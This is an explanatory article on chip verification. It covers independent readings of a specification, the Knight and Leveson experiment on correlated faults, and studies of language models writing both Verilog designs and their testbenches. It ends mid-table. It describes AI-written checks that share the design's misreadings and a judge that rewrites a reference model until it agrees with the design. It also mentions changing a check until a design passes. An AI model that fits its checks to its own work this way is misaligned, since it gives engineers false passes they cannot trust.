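# When AI writes both a chip design and the checks on it

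## How chip designs are checked, and why two people read the specification

Functional verification is the part of chip design in which engineers check, before manufacturing, that a circuit does what its written specification requires. It takes roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with 604 participants. Chip makers usually have one engineer design the circuit and another write its checks, so that the second can catch what the first misread in the specification. AI agents can now do both jobs from one specification. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), based on the same survey, 82.8 percent of participants reported using AI in verification beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0 percent described it as broadly integrated. Writing testbenches and tests was among the leading uses. The usefulness of such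 a check depends on which errors it shares with the design, and on what, if anything, made the two differ.

### From specification to silicon

A specification is a document, mostly prose, with tables and timing diagrams. A designer works from it to write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuit does on each clock cycle in a language such as Verilog, SystemVerilog or VHDL. The clock is a signal that switches between 0 and 1 at a steady rate. At each rising edge, the circuit's storage elements take on new values and hold them until the next rising edge. Synthesis software then turns the RTL into logic gates, and a foundry makes the chip.

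Nobody can rewire a finished chip, so fixing one often requires a new set of masks, the stencils a foundry uses to print the chip's layers. An older vendor paper, Synopsys' *Delivering Functional Verification Engagements*, put the cost of one set at two to three million dollars for 28-nanometre chips. Aerne, Attarha and colleagues (2022), in *The Best Verification Strategy You've Never Heard Of*, estimated that a bug in a 5-nanometre chip costs about 41,000 times as much to find and fix after manufacture as during coding. Intel (2011) expected to spend $700 million on repairs and replacements for a faulty chipset that had already reached the market.

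Bugs still get through. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster, chief scientist for verification at Siemens, wrote that only 5 percent of respondents on custom-chip projects reported success with their first silicon in 2026, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. He lists logic and functional errors among the major reasons for remaking a chip, but he doesn't blame the decline on any single cause, since firmware, power, timing and security problems also play a part.

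### Four kinds of check

Engineers check chip designs mainly with a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated design and checks its outputs. *A Specman Testbench*, Efody's tutorial for one commercial testbench tool, uses the example of a chip that handles Ethernet packets. A generator creates packets of every legal length, along with some deliberately broken ones. A driver turns each packet into the bits and handshakes that the chip's pins need, and a collector reassembles the chip's output. A scoreboard then checks whether the result is the packet that should have come out. This last step is the hard part because it requires a source for the correct output.

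The correct outputs often come from a reference model, a separate program that computes them. The testbench compares the design's outputs with the model's. For a processor, the reference model executes the same instructions and tracks what every register should hold.

An assertion is a formal statement of one required behaviour over time, for example that a grant follows every request within three cycles. A simulator can check an assertion during a run and report the cycle in which the design violates it.

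Simulation only covers the runs that someone has time for, however. A circuit with 1,000 storage bits has 2^1000 possible states, or about 10^301, and McDermott and Warner (2018), in *Introduction to Design Verification*, a University of Texas lecture, plot numbers of that kind against the count of protons in the universe. A formal proof avoids the sampling. The tool takes the RTL and an assertion and reasons about all permitted inputs at once, and it either proves the assertion or finds a way to violate it, as Agnisys' *Addressing DV Professionals’ Need to Reduce Verification Errors in Complex Designs* explains. (On a large design it may also run out of time or memory and do neither.)

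Real projects combine these methods. The verification plans for OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project, cover the testbench, reference models and assertions, and include goals for formal proof where they apply.

None of the four compares the RTL with the specification itself, which is written in English and can't be simulated. A simulator compares the RTL with something a person wrote after reading the specification, and that person may have misread it. This applies to formal proof as much as to a homemade testbench, because even an exhaustive proof about the RTL doesn't show that the assertion was the right thing to prove. The checking code is also hard to get right, even for a careful person. Brownell, of the chip maker Analog Devices, notes in *Who's Watching the Watchmen?* that the testbench is often much larger than the RTL and that its bugs are just as dangerous. Agnisys, which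 sells tools for generating such code and so has an interest in the point, adds that engineers often trace a failing test to a mistake in the testbench or an assertion rather than in the hardware.

### Two readings of one text

Designers used to verify their own circuits. Foster dates the separation of the two jobs to around the 1990s, according to SemiWiki, a semiconductor news site. Aerne and colleagues present survey figures showing that between 2007 and 2020 the average peak number of verification engineers on a chip project rose from 4.8 to 11.4, while that of designers rose from 7.8 to 10.3. The first reason they list for having separate verification engineers is to get an independent interpretation of the specification. Another is that testbenches became complex enough to need specialists.

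McDermott and Warner draw the idea as two paths from the specification, one for the design and one for its verification, that must converge at the end. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Simulation-Based Approach* credits this model to Bergeron, who published it in 2000. Efody's conference paper *Who takes the driver seat for ISO 26262 and DO 254 verification?* describes the second path in more detail. The verification team in effect interprets the specification several times. It writes a plan of everything that needs checking, then a random generator, which involves deciding which inputs are legal, and then a reference model or scoreboard. If all of these agree with the RTL when the team runs them together, Efody considers it safe to assume that the engineers understood the specification correctly. Safety standards for cars and aircraft call for more, including some independence between author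 and checker.

When the two engineers read the specification differently, either of them may be wrong, or the text may be at fault. McDermott and Warner give an example from the specification of a DMA engine, the part of a chip that moves data without the processor's help. When a transfer is complete, the engine raises an interrupt (a signal that asks for the processor's attention) if interrupts are enabled, and otherwise goes idle. If the auto-restart bit is set, the engine starts again immediately. The text leaves open whether the processor must clear the interrupt first when interrupts and auto-restart are both enabled. The designer could build an engine that restarts without waiting, while the verifier writes a testbench that requires it to wait. The first simulation of this case would then fail, even though both had followed the specification. Somebody would have to ask the architect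 which behaviour was intended and get the text fixed. An engineer writing both the design and the testbench would have picked one behaviour, quite possibly without noticing the ambiguity.

Engineers have long argued about whether any of this requires separate teams. Goering (2005), in *Panelists debate role of design, verification teams*, reported one such argument from DVCon, the industry's Design and Verification Conference. Andrew Piziali of Verisity, which made verification software, argued for separation because an independent team would interpret the specification for itself. He wanted that team to review the earliest drafts, and claimed that working the specification into the design process could double first-time silicon quality.

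Most of the panel was less keen. Kevin Normoyle of Azul Systems preferred to organise around skills rather than around the two teams. Foster, who then worked at Jasper Design Systems, accepted that the separation was needed but had seen designers hand over their work and stop taking responsibility for it. Limor Fix of Intel's research labs objected that engineers design first and annotate their intent afterwards, when they should begin with the assertions. Gary Smith, an analyst at Gartner Dataquest, said that verification productivity drops by 25 percent when the teams are separate. He would have kept a separate team only for emulation and regression testing (re-running old tests after each change) and moved everyone else in with the designers. Goering's report gives no data behind Smith's 25 percent or Piziali's twofold improvement, so both are best taken as the opinions of experienced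 people.

Sandler, in *Design, Verification*, goes further than the panel. He sees no real distinction between design and verification and thinks engineers should swap roles from one block to the next. He also points out that designers check their own work however the company is organised, since anyone who builds a new block writes at least a rudimentary testbench to see whether it basically works. Narayan and Symons, in *I created the Verification Gap*, interviewed people across the industry, though they make clear that the sample wasn't scientific. They heard complaints that fit Sandler's account, including managers who created an "us versus them" atmosphere and verifiers who never met with the designer during planning.

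Still, Sandler grants that it is often useful to apply "different intellects" to one design. The critics object to the wall between designers and verifiers, but hardly anyone on either side disputes the value of having a second person read the specification. Designers' own tests are good at catching slips, where the designer meant one thing and typed another. They are close to useless when the designer misunderstood what the design should do, because the test's expected answer rests on the same misunderstanding. The second reader is there to catch these errors.

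The critics' remedy has a drawback that they don't discuss. A verifier who asks the designer what a paragraph means will usually adopt the designer's reading of it. Efody therefore recommends in his tutorial that the two teams communicate only through a specification that somebody else wrote, so that the scoreboard doesn't become a "carbon copy" of the chip, including its bugs. He admits that he has never seen this done. The specification was usually not good enough, too detailed, or written by the design team.

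### A timer with two readings

Suppose a timer's specification requires it to "raise an interrupt after PERIOD cycles". Software sets PERIOD to 4 and enables the timer at clock edge 0. One reader takes the sentence to mean that the interrupt goes up at the fourth edge after that. Another takes "after" to mean that four cycles must finish first, and that the interrupt goes up at the next edge, the fifth. Both readings are defensible. But a neighbouring block, designed by a third engineer, works only if the interrupt goes up at the fourth edge, so raising it at the fifth is a bug on this chip.

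In the RTL the difference comes down to one comparison:

```
if (count == PERIOD - 1) irq <= 1;   // fourth edge
if (count == PERIOD)     irq <= 1;   // fifth edge
```

The counter is 0 after edge 0 and goes up by one at each later edge. At each edge, the circuit acts on the value the counter held just before it. That value is 3 at edge 4, so the first version raises the interrupt there. The second version needs a value of 4, so it raises the interrupt at edge 5.

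The testbench for this timer sets PERIOD to 4, enables the timer, counts edges until the interrupt goes high, and compares the count with the number its author thinks is correct. The design and the testbench can each be based on either of the two readings, so there are four possible pairings.

| Interrupt in the design | Interrupt required by the testbench | Test result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
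| Fourth edge | Fourth edge | Pass | Correct design, correct check |
| Fourth edge | Fifth edge | Fail | False alarm: the design is correct and the check is wrong |
| Fifth edge | Fourth edge | Fail | The check has caught a real bug |
| Fifth edge | Fifth edge | Pass | False pass: the design is wrong and its check accepts it |

When a test fails because the designer and the verification engineer read a sentence in the specification differently, both go back to that sentence. They may need the architect, or the author of the neighbouring block, to tell them which of them was right, but they will find out that the sentence has two meanings. The bug gets through only if both misread the sentence in the same way, because the test then passes, just as it does when both read it correctly.

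A second reader makes a false pass less likely. Suppose that one engineer in ten would take the fifth-edge reading (an invented figure). If one author writes both the timer and the testbench and reads the sentence the same way each time, the false pass happens 1 time in 10. If two engineers read it independently, both take the fifth-edge reading 1 time in 100. In another 18 cases out of 100 they disagree and a test fails. Half of those failures are false alarms, which are one source of the lost productivity that worried the panel. The figure of 1 in 100 assumes that the two engineers' errors are independent, but John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption on programmers and had to reject it.

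An assertion written by someone who holds the fifth-edge reading would not catch the error in the wrong design. It would require the interrupt to stay low through edge PERIOD after the timer is enabled, then go high at edge PERIOD + 1. With PERIOD at 4, the wrong design's interrupt is low after edges 1, 2, 3 and 4 and goes high at edge 5, so the assertion holds. It would also hold in random tests with a thousand other values of PERIOD, and a formal tool could produce a valid proof of it for every value. A reference model by the same author would match the design too. The timer would then have passed four kinds of check, all based on the same reading of a single sentence in the specification.

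The bug may still surface when engineers simulate the block together with a neighbouring one, which reflects a third person's reading of the specification. The mismatch can show up if some test exercises the connection between the two blocks. Aerne and colleagues estimate that a bug found at that stage costs 24 times as much as one found during coding, compared with 8 times if the block's own tests had found it.

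### How a check loses its value

The timer that passes its check despite a bug is an example of *shared misreading*. The design and the check agree because both rely on the same wrong interpretation of the specification. This can happen even if the two people who wrote them never spoke to each other, because the same sentence in the specification can mislead them both.

An *inherited error* occurs when the author derives the check from the design, so the design's mistake becomes the expected result. For example, someone runs the timer, sees the interrupt go up at the fifth edge and enters 5 as the expected value. They haven't misread the specification and may not even have opened it.

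Often a testbench borrows from the design in ways that are harder to spot. Montesano and Litterick, in *Verification Mind Games*, describe a design that signals whether its data buffer is empty or full. A testbench that relies on those signals to decide when to send data, without checking them, can miss bugs in them. Some engineers run the testbench on the design's internal clock because more tests pass and the environment is running sooner, but this hides faults in the clock. Montesano and Litterick also discuss designs that send data without a clock signal, so the receiver must work out the timing from the data. The better a testbench's receiver adapts to whatever rate arrives, the less it checks. Their rule is that a testbench should use a signal from the design only after checking it.

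In a *shared omission*, the person writing the check leaves out a case that the designer also did not think to test, though neither has written anything incorrect. Montesano and Litterick give the example of a circuit that draws circles. A designer will test radii from the smallest valid circle to the largest, and may well say that a radius of zero is invalid and needs no test. In one such design they worked on, software was frequently producing circles of radius zero without the designer knowing.

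Another of their designs had a low-power mode, which software was meant to switch on by writing 1 to a certain bit and off by writing 0. But writing 0 when the bit was already 0 also switched the mode on. The obvious test writes 1, checks that the chip enters the mode, then writes 0 and checks that it leaves. This test passes despite the bug. Coverage, the usual measure of how much of a design the tests have exercised, would not have revealed the bug either, because a coverage report would have shown that the bit had held both values.

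The timer has a similar gap at PERIOD = 0. Random inputs offer some protection because, as Efody argues, they are good at producing legal situations the designers had not considered. But a person sets the generator's limits, and if that person also thinks a period of zero is silly, the generator will never produce one.

Finally, a sound check can lose its value if, after a design fails it, the author changes the check or fits the design to that particular check until the design passes.

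## What the Knight and Leveson experiment showed about independent authors

A second reader of a specification helps most when the two readers' mistakes are unrelated. The classic evidence on whether that happens comes from software, where engineers promoted N-version programming from the late 1970s onwards. Several people write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and a computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. As with the two readers of the timer's specification, the method is appealing because small failure rates multiply to an even smaller one, but the multiplication is valid only if the failures are unrelated.

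Some supporters also saw a way to test software without working out the correct answers by hand. They would run two versions on a huge number of inputs and accept any output on which both agreed. Chip engineers do much the same when they compare a design with a reference model, and they rely on the same multiplication of failure probabilities.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on an experiment in which 27 students each wrote the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The task came from an aerospace company. The program reads up to 100 simulated radar echoes, checks them against fifteen conditions (one is whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch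 an interceptor missile. It outputs 241 true-or-false results for each input. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of the 241 results was wrong or the program crashed.

Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification because an earlier project had used it and run into ambiguities. They told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions only by email, sending the answer to everyone when a question exposed a general flaw in the text. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have removed the same fault from every version.

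Knight and Leveson then ran all the students' programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which the earlier project had already run on several million. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 127 such inputs. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence.

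As far as anyone can tell, the students hadn't copied from their classmates, since programs from both campuses shared the same faults. One Virginia program failed on 2,297 inputs and one Irvine program on 936. By chance, both would have failed on about two of the same inputs, but they both failed on 325.

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, of which about half involved two or more programs. The faults they describe as unshared are mostly slips. For example, one student typed the wrong array index in a function call, and the program failed 1,297 times. The shared faults look more like gaps in understanding. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can compute the angle at one of them and check whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first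 failed on all 37 inputs where the second did. If one of these students had been designing a chip and the other writing its reference model, the chip and the model could well have given the same wrong answer.

Programs with the same fault don't always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is sound in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds. The fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but more than one of them failed on the same input only eight times.

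Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguous specification, so their experiment is evidence about the mistakes people make when the text is clear. An ambiguous sentence in a chip specification, like the one about the timer, gives two authors another way to make the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson offer two explanations for the high share of common faults, and both could be true. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone. Or programmers may also make many unrelated mistakes but remove most of them with compilers and ordinary testing, leaving the common misconceptions.

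### The dispute over the method

The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis, whose group at UCLA had developed the method, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They called the experiment a casual classroom exercise and said that the programs were short, the acceptance tests were too few, and nobody had imposed a proper development process on the students. They also cited their own experiment, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Only one identical pair appeared among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

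Knight and Leveson replied with some anger in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their result. They pointed out that their programs failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment that had published one. The six-language study had published no failure rates and hadn't tested independence. Counting identical faults couldn't show whether programs failed independently either, because some of their own programs had failed on the same inputs through faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ.

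Knight and Leveson's best answer to their critics is a replication by a group that included Kelly and was led by David Eckhardt of NASA. The group studied twenty programs written at four universities by a method close to the one UCLA recommended, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. This makes it hard to blame the original finding on sloppy procedure.

The complaint that the programmers were students is harder to dismiss, but it applies to the UCLA experiments too, and nobody in the dispute had data on professionals. Knight and Leveson suspected that students might make more random errors than professionals, in which case their experiment would have produced fewer coincident errors than industry does. They also mention that one participant with more than ten years of professional experience made some of the same errors as a student with none.

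The critics were right that the experiment doesn't show that using several versions is a bad idea, and Knight and Leveson had never claimed it did. In their data, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote failed on 0.004 percent of inputs on average, against 0.07 percent for single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001).

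### Uneven difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that people who never spoke to each other can still fail on the same parts of a task just because some parts are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the share of all the people who might have written the program whose version fails on input x. An easy input has a θ near 0, and an input on which four in ten authors' programs fail has a θ of 0.4. If two authors are chosen separately at random, the chance that both their programs fail on a particular input x is θ(x) times θ(x), so their failures on that input are independent.

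In use, however, the inputs vary. The chance that both authors fail on an input picked at random is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, written E[θ²]. Someone who assumes independence takes the average failure rate first and squares it afterwards, which gives E[θ]². The difference between these two quantities is the definition of the variance, so

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can come up is equally hard. Otherwise, two authors fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates predicts. Anyone who multiplies the rates is assuming, usually without noticing, that no part of the task is harder than any other.

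Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two coins thrown under the same condition. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another, and each condition applies half the time. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, the chance of two tails would be 0.25. It is actually half of 0.16 plus half of 0.36, or 0.26, because the coins share a condition, though nothing else connects them.

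The gap can be much larger when failures are rare. In another of their examples, 99 percent of inputs cause no program to fail, and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion. With the uneven difficulty they assumed, it takes seventeen.

Littlewood and colleagues reason that when one author fails on an unknown input, the input is probably a hard one, so the other author is more likely to fail on it too. The figure of 1 in 100 for the timer therefore holds only for a single sentence that one engineer in ten misreads, and is wrong as a forecast for a whole specification in which one reading in ten is mistaken on average.

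### Making the authors differ

In the Eckhardt and Lee model the two authors come from the same population, and nothing makes them differ except chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if a project imposes a difference, for instance by requiring two programming languages or two design methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θA(x) and θB(x), and the chance that an author from each side fails on a random input is

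E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

When the two authors use different methods, a covariance replaces the variance. It measures whether inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are mostly easy for method B, the two authors fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This possibility is the theoretical case for forced diversity, in which a project requires authors to work in different ways as well as separately.

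Since (θA − θB)² can't be negative, E[θA θB] is never more than the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. A mixed pair therefore does at least as well as the average of the two unmixed pairs. It may still do worse than two authors who both use the better method, because if B is poor enough, the loss in quality outweighs the gain from variety.

The formula also doesn't show which methods to choose. Two authors using different programming languages may avoid different slips but still misunderstand the geometry in the same way. Littlewood and Miller proved that a negative covariance is possible, but achieving one requires finding methods whose programs tend to fail on different inputs.

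### A hundred clauses

An invented example shows the size of these effects. In Eckhardt and Lee's work, x is an input to a program, but the same arithmetic works if x is a clause of a specification and θ(x) is the share of engineers who would misread it. Suppose a specification has 100 clauses, of which 90 are clear, with θ = 0.01, and 10 are awkward, with θ = 0.41. On average, an engineer misreads 0.9 clear clauses and 4.1 awkward ones, or 5 percent of the specification.

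If the design and its check rest on one reading, the expected number of clauses that both get wrong is 5. If a second engineer writes the check and the two engineers' errors are fully independent, the number is 100 × 0.05², or 0.25. If the two engineers come from the same population, it is 90 × 0.01² + 10 × 0.41², or about 1.69. In that case the second engineer removes about two thirds of the shared misreadings, compared with 95 percent if the errors were independent.

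Nearly all of the 1.69 comes from the ten awkward clauses. If the first engineer has misread a clause, there is a 34 percent chance that the second has misread it too, compared with 5 percent for clauses overall.

Suppose the second engineer uses a different method, which also has ten awkward clauses but not necessarily the same ten. The result then depends on how many of those clauses the two methods share.

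| Who reads the specification for the check | Expected clauses misread on both sides |
|---|---|
| Nobody: the designer's reading serves for both | 5 |
| A second engineer of the same kind | 1.69 |
| A different method, five awkward clauses in common | 0.89 |
| A different method, one awkward clause in common | 0.25 |
| A different method, none in common | 0.09 |
| Fully independent errors, for comparison | 0.25 |

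In this example, the different method has to avoid nine of the ten awkward clauses just to match independence. Rewriting the awkward clauses is another remedy. Because the calculation squares θ, halving the chance that an engineer misreads a clause quarters the chance that two engineers both misread it.

All of these figures except the 5 are upper bounds on the shared misreadings that lead to a false pass. They count every clause that both engineers get wrong, but if the engineers get a clause wrong in different ways, a test fails. If every clause had two equally likely wrong readings, failing tests would expose half of the 1.69. The 5 would stay the same, because the design and the tests would both follow a single reading.

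Joseph argued that Knight and Leveson were wrong to count every failure by a majority of versions, because an N-version system gives a wrong result only if the wrong answers are similar. They replied that a system which produces no usable answer has also failed. They were surely right about software flying an aircraft. Joseph's argument applies better to a chip design and its check, because a disagreement between the two before manufacture is a success.

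### From a voter to a testbench

A voter has to produce the right answer, while a testbench only has to reject a wrong one. Some two-version systems in use in the 1980s worked more like a testbench. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's slat and flap control, in which two programs ran on different processors and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much, without having to identify which program was at fault.

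Checking an answer can also be easier than computing it. To check a circuit that divides whole numbers, a testbench can multiply the quotient by the divisor, add the remainder, and confirm that the result equals the original number and that the remainder is smaller than the divisor. The verifier doesn't have to write a division algorithm, so they may avoid the designer's mistakes. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the two tasks have different patterns of difficulty. But this only helps with errors in carrying out the division. If the specification is vague about what the circuit should do when the divisor is zero, both engineers have to interpret the same vague sentence and could misread it in the same way.

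However, a testbench checks far fewer inputs. It runs only before the chip ships, whereas redundant programs run side by side for as long as the system is in use, and any input they receive can reveal a difference between them. The student program that failed on 37 inputs in a million because of the forgotten 180 degrees had less than a 1 percent chance of receiving one of those inputs in its 200 acceptance tests. Even a flawless reference model would have revealed no error on the other inputs. The hundred-clause calculation doesn't account for this because it assumes that the tests exercise every clause.

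The reason authors fail together carries over most directly to AI-written designs and checks. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson of eight versions of a program, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind the correlated failures. They thought this made sense because people who construct test data are likely to make the same common errors as the programmers. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) extends the argument to coding agents, which can misread a specification and base both the program and its tests on that one misreading.

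Keeping authors apart also has a drawback that the formulas leave out. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because separate teams would have required limits on communication between software and system engineers. Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against errors in the requirements. Efody's rule of communicating only through the specification has the same drawback, because it makes it harder for either team to learn that the specification is wrong.

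The probability models can't predict how a particular pair of authors will do, because θ(x) is an average over everyone who might have done the job. Estimating θ(x) for a single input requires many programs written separately to the same specification, and in the 1980s that meant recruiting a class of students. Language models have made such programs easy to produce. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), this has led people to experiment with many versions again. It has also let researchers measure how often different language models make the same mistakes.

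## One model writes the Verilog and the testbench

A language model that writes Verilog can also write a testbench for it, run the two together and fix whatever fails, without waiting for an engineer. Each run has the same four possible outcomes as the timer's test.

| Design | Testbench | Outcome | What can cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | Correct pass | Both follow the specification wherever the tests look |
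| Correct | Rejects | False alarm | A misreading or slip in the testbench |
| Wrong | Rejects | Bug caught | An error that the testbench doesn't share |
| Wrong | Accepts | False pass | A shared misreading, an inherited error, or a case nobody tested |

If the design and the testbench share a misreading, it can only show up as a false pass, where the testbench accepts a wrong design. Counting false passes requires a trusted testbench that the model never sees. Two public benchmarks, VerilogEval and RTLLM, provide one for each problem. VerilogEval has 156 small design tasks adapted from the teaching website HDLBits, and the current version of RTLLM has 50 larger ones. A researcher lets the model accept designs with its own testbench, then runs the accepted designs through the benchmark's testbench and counts the failures.

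### How many accepted designs are wrong

*AutoVeriFix* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) made this count for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that were already more than two years old. A language model first uses the specification to write a reference model in Python and some test inputs. If the inputs exercise less than 85 percent of the lines in the Python program, the language model is given the missed lines and adds more inputs. A language model then writes the Verilog from the same specification and corrects it until its outputs match those of the Python program.

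Using two languages is a form of forced diversity, and it suited these language models because they were much better at Python than at Verilog. GPT-4's Python reference models were correct for 94 to 98.6 percent of the problems, depending on the benchmark. Its unaided Verilog was correct in only 43.5 percent of attempts at VerilogEval's handwritten problems.

Without the coverage step, about 30 percent of the designs accepted with GPT-3.5 were wrong, as were 22 to 29 percent of those accepted with GPT-4. With the step, the figures fell below 12 percent for GPT-3.5 and below 9 percent for GPT-4. On RTLLM, the GPT-4 figure fell from 28.4 to 7.6 percent. The coverage step changes the test inputs but not the expected behaviour in the Python reference model, so most of the original false passes must have come from cases the tests had missed rather than from a misreading in that model.

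Some of the remaining false passes may well be misreadings, since GPT-4's Python program was wrong for 6 percent of the RTLLM problems. When the program is wrong, the repair loop does harm because it pushes a correct design to reproduce the program's mistake. Tan and colleagues found that every design their testbenches rejected really was wrong, but the loop may have contributed to this result by turning some false alarms into false passes.

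It is also unclear how much the two models differed. The paper attributes the Verilog to a "different LLM", but reports results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separately and doesn't specify which model did which job.

Tan and colleagues call their measure a false positive rate. That name usually means the share of wrong designs that a testbench accepts, whereas they report the share of accepted designs that are wrong. The two can be far apart. Let w be the share of designs that are wrong and m the share of wrong designs that the testbench accepts. If it accepts every correct design, the share of accepted designs that are wrong is

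wm / (wm + 1 − w).

This depends on how good the designs were to begin with. Kong, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2026), in *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs*, tested models writing Verilog unaided on VerilogEval. GPT-4-turbo got 62.8 percent of the problems right, and Anthropic's newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 85.3 percent. Suppose that a testbench accepts 40 percent of wrong designs from either model (an invented figure). Then 19 percent of GPT-4-turbo's accepted designs would be wrong, but only 6 percent of Claude's, even though the testbench is equally bad at catching errors in both cases. A low figure for a 2026 model would therefore not be evidence that it had become better at checking its own work.

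Ping, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *VERIMOA*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write both the Verilog and the testbenches. In their system, six agents at a time write candidate designs, a testbench scores each candidate, and the best ones become examples for the next round of agents. Ping and colleagues first scored the candidates with the benchmarks' trusted testbenches, then with testbenches that GPT-4o-mini had written. They used the trusted testbenches for the final grading in both cases.

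Switching to the model's own testbenches lowered the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 72.43 to 67.84 percent on VerilogEval, and from 64.23 to 60.51 percent on RTLLM. With three or five attempts, the loss was smaller, down to 2.83 points. These numbers don't measure the false-pass rate, because a wrong candidate that gets a perfect score matters only if later agents copy it instead of a better one. Ping and colleagues attribute the small loss to the limited role of the testbenches in their system. A flow that stops work on a design as soon as it passes would depend on its testbenches much more.

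The same study shows that errors usually carry over when a model derives one program from another. Some of the agents wrote a C++ or Python version first and then translated it into Verilog. On RTLLM, 67.94 percent of the Verilog passed the trusted testbench when the intermediate program was correct, compared with 3.48 percent when it was wrong. If a flow used the same Python program as its reference model, the design and its check would share nearly all of the program's mistakes.

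### Errors that the design did not share

A model can also get the testbench wrong and the design right. In *VHDLSuite*, Shen, Shao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate Verilog designs and their testbenches into VHDL and to repair each pair until the simulation passed. One design was a 64-bit Johnson counter, which shifts its bits one place to the right on each clock cycle and puts the inverse of the dropped bit in the top position. Starting from all zeros, it should have ones in its top 20 bits after 20 cycles.

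The pair needed four rounds of repair, though the counter was correct from the start. The testbench had extra waits that made it sample the output on the wrong clock edge, and the model had written a wrong 64-bit constant as the expected value after 20 cycles. If Shen and colleagues had allowed fewer than four rounds, they would have thrown out a correct design.

These false alarms are harmless errors, because they made the simulation fail, which let somebody find them. They also resemble the unshared faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment, most of which were slips. But the model was translating existing code, so the case shows little about what happens when it misunderstands a prose specification.

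Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PRO-V*, measured false alarms on all 156 VerilogEval problems using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Its testbenches accepted the known correct design for 87.17 percent of the problems. A testbench that tests a point the model misread must reject a correct design, so at most about 13 percent of these testbenches could have accepted a wrong design because of a shared misreading.

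Zhao and colleagues tested whether the testbenches reject wrong designs by running them on variants of each correct design. A language model had made the variants by introducing small changes, which left 82 percent of them faulty. For 76.28 percent of the problems, the generated testbench reached the same verdict as the trusted one on every variant. The figure was 90.12 percent for circuits without memory and 61.33 percent for circuits with memory, where timing matters. The share of faulty designs rejected may well be higher than these figures, since a single wrong verdict counts against the whole problem.

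However, seeded faults are a poor substitute for a model's own mistakes. Each seeded fault changes a detail of a correct design, and there is no particular reason for the testbench to contain the same error. When a model writes both the design and the testbench, its errors come from how it read the specification, so the testbench may contain the same ones.

The system also includes a judge, a language model that is called when a design fails. It uses the specification, the failure report, the reference model and the design to decide whether the reference model or the design is wrong. If it picks the reference model, the system rewrites that model until it agrees with the design. Zhao and colleagues report that the judge was right 96.24 percent of the time. That figure appears to include the 87.17 percent of problems where nothing had failed. If so, the judge was right in about 71 percent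 of the problems where something had failed.

More importantly, they tested the judge only on designs known to be correct, so the right answer was always to blame the reference model. A judge that always did so would have scored perfectly. If the design were wrong, the same rewrite would create an inherited error.

### Voting among designs from one model

A flow without a trusted testbench needs another way to decide whether the design or the testbench is wrong. One way is to have the model generate many designs and take a vote among them. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (Xu, Li and Schlichtmann, 2026) explains that CorrectBench, a system for generating testbenches, does this. Two of CorrectBench's developers helped write that survey.

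CorrectBench builds on an earlier system, AutoBench, which splits the testbench into a driver that feeds inputs to the design in a series of test scenarios and a Python checker that computes the expected outputs and compares them with the actual ones. CorrectBench has the language model write up to 20 designs per testbench from the same specification, according to Zhao and colleagues, and not all of them are expected to be correct. It runs the testbench on each design and records which scenarios fail. If only a few designs fail a scenario, those designs are probably wrong. If most of them fail it, CorrectBench treats the testbench as faulty and has the language model revise that part.

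The timer from earlier shows when this works. Its interrupt should go high at the fourth clock edge, not the fifth. Suppose the model writes ten designs.

| Designs using the fourth edge (correct) | Designs using the fifth edge (wrong) | Edge the testbench expects | Designs that fail | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
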